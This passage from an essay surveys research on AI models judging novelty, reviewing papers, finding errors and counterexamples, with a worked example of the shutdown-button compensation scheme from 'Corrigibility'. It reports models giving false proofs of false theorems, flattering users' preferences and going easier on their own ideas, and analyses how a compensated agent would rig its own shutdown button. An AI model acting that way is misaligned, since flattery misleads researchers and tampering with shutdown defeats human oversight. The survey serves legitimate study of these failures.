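The unstable verdicts also cast doubt on claims about systems that generate research ideas, because developers often use a model judge to show that their system's ideas are more novel than another's. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from stronger and weaker models. Changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A reported improvement smaller than that could come from the wording of the judge's prompt.

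### Questions written by models and by researchers

If judges overrate generated ideas, they should disagree with experts who compare those ideas with human ones. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests this with research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals because nobody has to assess a method. Its collection, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that researchers pursued in 746 recent computer science papers. A model reconstructed these questions from the papers. Other models then read the earlier papers that had inspired the researchers and wrote five questions of their own.

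Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on three qualities, including how far it went beyond the obvious next step. When the judges saw one question at a time, both gave GPT-5.5's best question a higher score than the authors' on this measure in 27% of cases. When they saw all the questions together, the share rose to 49%.

For 50 of the cases, two experts in the field compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing who had written which.

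| Who judged | Authors' question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. GPT-5.5 won a case if any one of its five questions scored higher than the authors' single question. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would have given GPT-5.5 the win 83% of the time, about as often as Gemini did. The table therefore doesn't prove that Gemini favours generated questions, though it does show that Gemini's scores didn't reflect the first expert's preference for the authors' questions. The second expert's preference was milder, at 28 cases to 19, and could be due to chance.

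The experts objected that many of the generated questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow and stayed too close to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the judges rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3. Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's broadest questions 1.35. Its novelty scores had not reflected this narrowness, but its ratings on the more specific question did. Comparing embeddings would not have helped, because the authors' questions were closer in wording and topic to the background papers than the generated ones were.

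A narrow question of this kind, like the student's two-button question, is unanswered and points to a real gap, but it adds little. Such questions will score well if the scoring prompt includes filling a gap as a criterion but not the size of the gap.

Written assessments have similar weaknesses. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' comments on the novelty claims of 1,684 papers from the EMNLP 2023 conference with the reviewers' comments. GPT-4o, one of the better general models, covered about 23% of the points reviewers had made about novelty and made fewer negative comments than they did. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, was too negative. Coverage was low partly because the models saw only the claims in each paper's introduction, while reviewers also draw on their knowledge of the field.

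### Generous scores and discouraging answers

Models overrate generated ideas when they score them, yet make open questions sound old in conversation. Their tendency to give middle grades could partly explain this. If a model gives almost everything a 3, it overrates the two-button question by one grade and underrates a truly original proposal by two. In conversation, it describes a grade 3 idea, one whose parts exist but whose combination is new, as "partly studied".

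Zyskind's results fit this explanation. For his 40 questions from newly accepted papers, all of them open, he compared the systems' novelty grades with their ordinary answers. When a system had graded a question 2, its answer plainly described the question as open in only 9% of cases, compared with 54% at grade 3 and 73% at grade 4. A system's judgment of how much a question adds seems to influence its account of whether anyone has answered it.

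A tendency to choose middle scores can't explain mistakes in pairwise comparisons, where the judge has to pick a winner. Those mistakes probably have more to do with the judge not having earlier papers to compare the ideas with. In Sternlicht and colleagues' standard set-up, the judge is given only the two ideas, so a fluent description of a familiar combination can seem new. A model answering a researcher's question has usually just run a search and has the closest papers in its context. These papers cause much of the hedging, and they also lowered the grades on Zyskind's ladders.

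The requests also differ. Asking whether a question fills a gap encourages the model to look for a gap, and generated questions usually include one. When a researcher asks whether anyone has studied something, the wording encourages the model to list everything related. These explanations are tentative because they combine results from different models and different ideas. A direct test would give the same model generated ideas and ideas from new papers, and ask for a score and an ordinary answer about each.

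Until somebody runs that test, a researcher can ask the model separately whether an idea has already been studied and how new it is. A grade of 3 carries little information, because models give it to so many ideas. A researcher with several ideas will learn more by having the model compare them in pairs, in both orders and with at least two differently worded prompts. If the winner changes with the wording, the comparison is best treated as a tie.

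## Criticism of finished papers

A new idea can still be wrong, so researchers also ask models to look for flaws. Most evidence on how well models do this comes from peer review, in which other researchers read a finished paper and report its problems to the authors and editors. Models take part in peer review in three ways, and a good result in one is weak evidence of how well they do in the others.

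Suppose a student submits a paper on the compensation scheme for shutdown, and a reviewer writes only that its assumptions are unrealistic. A model can give feedback on that review, such as a request to specify which assumptions, though the criticism still comes from a person. A model can also write a full review, which requires judging what matters as well as what is wrong. Or it can search the paper for errors, such as a plus sign in the formula for f(a) that should be a minus.

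### Feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment with feedback on reviews, conducted at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Their system made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two wrote suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that only restated the review or suggested nothing constructive. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and most of the rest were already good enough.

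The system looked for vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After feedback that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 and a particular dataset instead.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the typical benefit, because Thakkar and colleagues chose those 100 reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review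 quality*, Zou and Thakkar write that this result fits the tool's purpose of improving the discussion rather than arguing for or against a paper.

The trial is good evidence that a model can get critics to be more specific. It didn't test whether a model can find flaws in an idea, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add criticisms of its own. The system also rarely pointed out critics' misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

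Reviewers noticed this limitation. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, the reviewers rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for being constructive. One who revised a review reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The sample probably overrepresents people who found the tool useful, since 57% said they had revised, about twice the rate in the trial.

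### Reviews written by models

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. It added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on GPT-5. The model examined each paper in five stages, covering its overall argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and equations, and search the web to compare the paper with earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

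In the significance stage, the model had instructions to disregard preprints and other work without peer review. That may be reasonable for a machine-learning conference, but it would rule out much of the literature for an alignment paper, including every forum post.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. Biswas and colleagues do not give a response rate, but it must have been low. Only 2,009 of the questionnaires were about AI reviews, so at most 9% of the AI reviews were rated. Authors filled in 575 of those 2,009 questionnaires.

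Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews' largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents thought the AI reviews were worse on the other three criteria, with more emphasis on minor issues (by 0.38 points), more technical errors of their own (0.22) and more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

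Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that the review changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

The survey recorded the impressions of people who knew which reviews came from AI. Human reviewers also gave scores, and authors may rate a review harshly if it came with a low score. This may explain why the AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. The survey can't show whether the criticisms were right.

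AI reviews may also look thorough because they are long. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. It covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human did, but this advantage nearly disappeared after adjusting for length.

### What experts thought of each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, checked whether criticisms from human and AI reviewers were right. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked as an agent that could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and search the web.

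The scientists rated each criticism on three criteria, in order:

1. Correctness: does the paper really have this problem, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
2. Significance: if the criticism is correct, does it matter? A 2 means that dealing with it would meaningfully improve the paper, a 1 that it matters only marginally, and a 0 that the reviewer should have left it out.
3. Evidence: if the criticism is correct and matters at least marginally, does the reviewer support it well enough?

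A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
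| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Its lead in the last column is too large to be explained by chance, while the other two models scored about the same as the top-rated human.

The percentages don't show how many criticisms each reviewer made. Kim and colleagues limited each model to five criticisms per paper, and the models made about four on average, while human reviewers made almost nine. A human who lists every small problem lowers their percentage. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 to those from GPT-5.2, so an author would get about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

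The limit probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though. Kim and colleagues later let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to 15 criticisms instead of five. It made about seven, and a model judge still rated around 95% of them as fully positive.

GPT-5.2's lead comes mostly from significance, the criterion on which the scientists agreed least. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to make a real difference harder to detect. But the AI reviews had a distinctive format, a claim followed by supporting quotes, and a shared preference for that format could have raised the reviews' ratings.

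This is the best evidence so far that a model can write criticism worth reading. We can learn less from it about whether a model would notice that an entire idea is hopeless, because all 82 papers were eventually published in *Nature* journals, so few of them can have had a flaw that serious.

### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists also left written comments, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 weaknesses and 6 strengths. The most common weakness, in 54 of 260 critical comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that nobody could reproduce the analysis in a particle physics paper because the paper did not list certain parameters. The expert agreed that they were missing, but explained that CERN keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. A model's review of *Corrigibility* might similarly include a request for experiments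 with trained agents, which would have been odd to expect of a theoretical workshop paper in 2015.

Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 described cases where a model reported something missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues think this happens because an agent that has read too many files to hold at once replaces them with a summary that leaves out details.

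A reader can expose the second kind of mistake by searching the paper. The mistake in the objection to the physics paper is harder to expose, because everything in the objection was true except the implication that the authors had done something wrong. According to *PremiseCheck* (2026), which reuses ratings from Kim and colleagues' study, many of the criticisms experts called incorrect were errors of judgment like this one, so checking the facts would not catch them.

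The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods (45 of 132 positive comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). GPT-5.2 found that a paper's main equation and its algorithm gave different ways to build a wavefunction, and used the code to show that the difference mattered. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

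### Searching for errors

Expert ratings measure precision, because the experts only see the criticisms a reviewer made. To measure recall, researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a model finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. Several models and two commercial review tools then looked for them between March and June 2026.

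| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak cautions that differences of a few errors mean little, and that nobody checked all 100 by hand. GPT-5.5's score of 71 is not an estimate of how many real errors it would find, because the score depends on which errors Litvak chose. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made harder ones.

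Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested review systems on papers with planted errors from eight fields, including mathematics, genomics and econometrics. Their best system, which combined GPT-5.5 with the open-source program OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the errors. OpenAIReview, from a University of Chicago lab, goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims, so it can detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. With a single prompt and without OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 59.8%. The best result is very close to Litvak's 71%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two tests used different errors and Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without reasoning.

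Their results by type of error tell a researcher more than the total does.

| Type of error | Found by OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 85% |
| False claim | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70% |
| Small change in a formula | 47% |

The last type includes flipped signs. In the earlier compensation scheme example, f(a) was 10 − 2 = 8. If the minus sign were a plus, f(a) would be 12, and a press would be worth 14 units to the agent instead of 10. The agent would then prefer that somebody press the button. If the scheme's formula is as hard to check as those in the test, the system would miss this error about half the time.

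Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 planted errors, and it found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage dedicated to significance had detected 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some good criticisms when it put the final review together. A researcher who wants every possible objection should therefore ask for the full list of criticisms as well as the final review.

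Models find real errors too. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested models on 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to the correction or retraction of 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. A single call to a model caught more than half of the errors, and Google's tool caught nearly all. The models may have learned about some of the retractions in training, which would make the test easier.

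Google also offered the tool to authors before the deadline of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that it processed about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Of the respondents whose papers contained theory, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These authors had asked for feedback and faced a deadline. In a study described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers sent AI feedback to randomly selected preprint authors. Authors revised 4.4% of the papers that received feedback, compared with 3.9% of those that didn't.

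Finding an error in a paper is different from finding a flaw in its idea. Authors can correct a wrong sign without changing the idea, and a paper with no errors can still rest on an idea that will never work. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments from AI systems and human reviewers on 70 machine-learning papers. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. Criticism of an idea, particularly [a proposal that has no results yet](), consists mostly of these whole-paper comments.

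### Errors of omission

The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. In one paper, he removed the details of preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without this information, which a careful reviewer would ask for, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

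An inserted mistake usually conflicts with something else in the paper, so a model can find it by comparing passages. A deletion may leave no conflict, so the model has to know what a complete paper would contain to notice it. Kim and colleagues found that models often reported missing information when it was there, so their failure to notice deletions can't be explained by saying that they rarely report missing information.

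Omissions matter a great deal for alignment proposals. In *Corrigibility*, for example, every line of the compensated agent's formula is correct, but the formula gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown machinery working. It might help to give the model a list of what a proposal should contain. For a new variant of the scheme, a researcher could supply the five requirements from *Corrigibility* and ask the model to quote the passage showing that the variant meets each one. If the model can't find a passage for a requirement, the researcher can check whether the variant omits it.

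### Why pooling helps although models overlap

In Litvak's test, pooling all systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six different models, which together found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 points more than GPT-5.5 alone. These gains seem to conflict with another result from Kim and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers repeat each other much more than human reviewers do. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. In 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, both criticisms made the same objection to the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) likewise found that models named similar limitations in cancer research papers, while experts named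 different ones.

The gap between 21% and 3% is partly due to the length of the reviews. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, and 21% of 16 is about three matches. The two reviews may therefore share about three of their four criticisms, or fewer if one criticism matches several others. Two human reviews with the median of seven criticisms each form 49 pairs, and 3% of 49 is one or two matches, so they share one or two of their seven criticisms. AI reviewers still overlap more, but by a factor of perhaps four instead of seven.

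Pooling two models' findings can help even when they overlap heavily, because the gain depends on how many of the first model's missed errors the second one finds. Suppose two models each find 60 of 100 errors, with 48 in common. Together they find 72 errors, 12 more than either finds alone, even though both models found two thirds of those 72. If their successes were independent, they would have only 36 errors in common and find 84 together.

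Overlap therefore reduces the benefit of pooling but does not remove it. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83% of the errors together, but would have found over 99% if they had missed errors independently of each other. Similarly, one AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study raised 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms and three raised 46%, whereas three independent ones would have raised about 61%.

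The tasks also differed in how many criticisms a model could make. A model limited to five will tend to choose the most prominent problems, and other models will choose many of the same ones. The tests with planted errors had no such limit. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 50 comments per paper, so some could identify problems that other models missed.

Running the same model again is a poor substitute for using different ones. Litvak ran each model three times, and the extra runs found no additional errors. A model from another company is therefore a better choice for a second opinion, although different models may also miss the same errors. This could matter for a whole field if everyone consults the same few models.

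### The cost in false alarms

Pooling the models' comments also pools their mistakes. The 11 systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were duplicates, and some probably pointed to real flaws that the papers already had. Litvak didn't check how many comments were wrong, so his test can't show whether the 22 extra errors found by pooling justify reading them all.

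*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms, using 15 papers without planted errors from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10% of the comments to be clearly false. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Of those from the leading models, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of comments about general issues. A researcher who uses these models to review a paper that consists mainly of proofs, like much of the work on the shutdown problem, will probably spend a good part of the time refuting false objections.

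People who use these tools also complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model judge classified 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms, 17% as trivial, and 22% as correct, so users also reject some criticism that they should take seriously.

The reason to pool criticisms from several models is to find unusual ones, and keeping only the criticisms that more than one model makes would throw these away. Agreement may not be a strong sign of correctness either. In Kim and colleagues' study, 82% of the AI criticisms that no human had made were correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also made.

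## Counterexamples, and the tendency to agree with the author

An expert may need an hour to decide whether a criticism is fair, but a specific case in which a claim fails can settle the matter in minutes. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define such a case exactly. A claim consists of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if

H(x) ⇒ P(x) for every x,

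which means that everything that meets the conditions also satisfies the proposition. A counterexample is a single x that meets H but does not satisfy P. In the earlier example about odd numbers and primes, x is 9.

A reader can check a proposed counterexample to "if H, then P" by testing H and P on that one case, but someone looking for a counterexample may have to try millions of cases or think of an unusual construction, without knowing whether one exists.

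### The compensated agent and the coin

The third requirement in *Corrigibility* is that an agent should have no reason to cause its own shutdown button to be pressed. For the compensation scheme, the formal version of this requirement is that an agent maximising the compensated utility gains nothing by causing a press, whatever its normal goal, its options and their probabilities.

Soares and colleagues refute this claim with a coin and a tiny mechanical arm. The normal utility U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Suppose also that shutting down after a press is worth 2 under U_S, as in the earlier example. The calculation then has four steps:

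1. Find the average of U_N over the cases where nobody and nothing presses the button. If the agent only watches, the coin lands heads in half of these cases, so the average is 5. If the agent builds the arm, every tails leads to a press. The cases without a press are then all heads, and the average is 10.
2. Subtract the shutdown value of 2 to get the compensation f(a).
3. Add f(a) to the shutdown value to see what a press is worth.
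4. Compare the two actions.

| | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average value without a press | 5 | 10 |
| Compensation f(a) | 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Value with a press | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Overall value | 5 | 10 |

The agent builds the arm, which presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. This case meets every condition of the claim, but the conclusion is false. The coin still lands heads only half the time, so the arm achieves nothing useful and only moves the bad outcomes into the branch where the agent receives compensation.

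This is consistent with the theorem that the agent won't accept even a tiny loss merely to change the chance of a press. The arm also changes which outcomes coincide with a press, which raises the average in step 1. A model could therefore cite the theorem correctly and still wrongly conclude that the scheme removes every incentive to tamper with the button.

Soares and colleagues show that the fault extends well beyond coin tosses. If an arm already pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates the requirement not to prevent a press. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing damage after every setback, so that people shut it down. The fault comes from averaging over the cases in which no press happens. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. If the agent received only what this toss would have earned it without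 a press, it would get nothing for tails, and the arm would be pointless.

### When the definition is at fault

An apparent counterexample may really be an objection to a definition. To study manipulation, Soares and colleagues consider actions that reduce the agent's normal utility and make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They themselves mention a case that fits this description but that nobody would call manipulation. An agent takes extra trouble to ensure that a helper system obeys shutdown commands, which reassures its programmers so much that they become less likely to press the button.

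This counterexample doesn't affect their theorems, which are about actions that fit the description, whatever we call them. But it shows that the description covers some innocent behaviour. The arm example shows that the description also misses some manipulation, since the agent loses nothing by building the arm, and the arm makes a press more likely.

The two objections need different repairs. The coin case requires the researcher to change the formula or restrict the claim. In the case of the helpful agent, the formula may be fine, but the researcher needs a better definition of manipulation and must then check whether the proofs still work with it. Someone who confuses the two objections may drop a sound theorem or dismiss a real counterexample as a quibble about words.

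### Tests of finding failures

Sinha and colleagues built an early test from 324 faulty programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Each model received a problem and a faulty program, and had to write code that produced an input that made the program fail. Software checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and compared the program's output with that of a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model, succeeded for 8.6% of the programs, or 9.3% when it could see a correct solution. Its competition rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch.

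Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding a fault in a program can be harder for a model than solving the problem. That may be so, but they chose faults that were hard to find. They favoured programs that had passed all the official tests before another competitor found an input that broke them, and they removed the 14% that random inputs could break. The test dates from February 2025, and today's models are far stronger.

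Newer tests use open mathematical conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, all written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Models settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. With $200 per attempt, the best model settled 44% of a random subset of 100. Access to 476,000 papers did not raise the score on this subset, so the models' successes there apparently did not depend on finding the right paper.

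In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, one per paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them all, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those left after that. The median cost was under $2 per conjecture in each round. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A second copy of the model that produced each answer then checked it, and 84% of the answers passed. The share of correct answers may be lower, since a copy can repeat the original's mistakes.

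About 60% of the counterexamples that passed in the first two rounds were standard cases that a specialist would know to try. Some were very simple. One conjecture in number theory failed for the trivial group, which has a single element. Another conjecture failed for a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The prompts had told the models to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended, but many of the counterexamples probably exploited a condition that the authors had left out.

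A case like that refutes the conjecture as worded but gives little evidence about the idea behind it. It can still help the author, because the models often listed changes to the conjecture that would exclude the case. The author can add the missing condition and ask again.

The later rounds also show that a model's failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists. The first model left 118 conjectures unresolved. The next two models proposed counterexamples to 21 of these and proofs of 22.

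### Disproofs in 2026

The most famous AI disproofs of 2026 needed far more than a standard list of counterexamples. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Jenne and colleagues cite this as part of a dramatic shift in what AI can do in mathematics. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Because the conjecture is about growth, no single arrangement of points can refute it. A disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they contain enough pairs, so it takes much more work to check than the coin case. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof.

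The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July, is much easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never merges points that lie close together, and the conjecture was that it then has an inverse, so that it cannot merge distant points either. The counterexample sends (z₁, z₂, z₃) to three new coordinates, the last of which is

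2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, the last output coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the other coordinates takes a few more lines.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Roughly 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated July 20, the day of the announcement. Levent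 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the announcement, in which he credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

AI's results in mathematics extend beyond counterexamples like these. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems and found that 78 of them (21%) were counterexamples. The year's most famous result was a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics, on November 20.

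In Jenne and colleagues' random sample, by contrast, counterexamples made up 56% of the proposed solutions. The difference probably arises because famous conjectures have survived decades of attempts to break them, whereas whoever posed a new one may not have tried even the simplest cases. A new alignment proposal has usually had little testing either, so a researcher should ask a model to try the obvious cases first.

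### False claims that models accept

Jenne and colleagues told the models not to assume that a conjecture was true. Someone who likes an idea is more likely to ask for help proving it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested what happens when the idea is false. A model altered problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false theorems, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the results. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong.

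The test has 504 false theorems. GPT-5, the best of ten models, gave a supposed proof for 29% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, for 70%. Among theorems that called for a written proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could prove the original and 47.7% when it could not. A researcher is therefore more likely to get a false approval on problems the model can't solve.

The models did better when told to check the statement before proving it, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points. But most of the improvement across the models came from answers that proved the true version of the theorem without pointing out that the user's version was false. A researcher who skims such an answer could conclude that the original claim holds. Comparing the statement at the top of a proof, word for word, with the one in the request can catch this.

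Other models made similar mistakes. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a false theorem about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the smallest total edge weight. According to the expert who graded the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on made-up facts or overlooked some cases. GPT-5 Pro identified the theorem as false but then gave a supposed proof of a different false statement. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute a false statement in algebra, but missed the refutation and declared the statement correct.

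*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test with 87 false statements based on research papers from early 2026, and reports that models still often claim to prove false statements. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall in the same evaluation, scored 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad, so mathematical skill alone has not eliminated the problem.

The best models are hard to mislead on easy questions. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted false assertions from a supposed expert into simple word problems. The leading models mostly resisted them, and average accuracy fell by only 3%, though a small Llama model lost 17%. This fits the pattern in *BrokenMath*, where a model that can work out the answer is better at rejecting a false one.

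The most recent evidence comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released up to September 2026. It found that models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenged them, but had become more inclined to praise whatever a user prefers.

The finding about praise may be more relevant to alignment proposals. A model can support a correct answer to a sum by working it out, but it can rarely work out whether a proposal is promising, so the user's enthusiasm can have more influence on its assessment.

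### Whose idea it is

Petrov and colleagues also tested whether a model is less critical of its own ideas. They asked each model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false theorem from their collection, and asked for a proof. The models "proved" the false theorems up to 15.6 points more often than when the user had supplied them. A researcher who develops an idea with a model should therefore ask for criticism in a new conversation, where the model has no record of proposing it.

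That experiment varied whether the theorem seemed to be the model's own, and the experiment on praise varied what the user preferred. Neither shows whether a model judges "my proposal" more favorably than "a proposal by someone else". Researchers could test this by submitting the same flawed proposal as the user's own, as a stranger's and with no author named, then comparing how often the model finds the flaw. Until they do, the safest choice is not to say who wrote the proposal, which has no drawback for the researcher.

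A model can disagree without exercising independent judgment. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that current models habitually object to some small part of a claim, whether or not it is true. Horn quotes Claude Opus 5.5 calling a claim wrong as literally stated but "a weaker version of it" plausible. This is one user's impression, but an objection of that form could apply to almost any alignment proposal.

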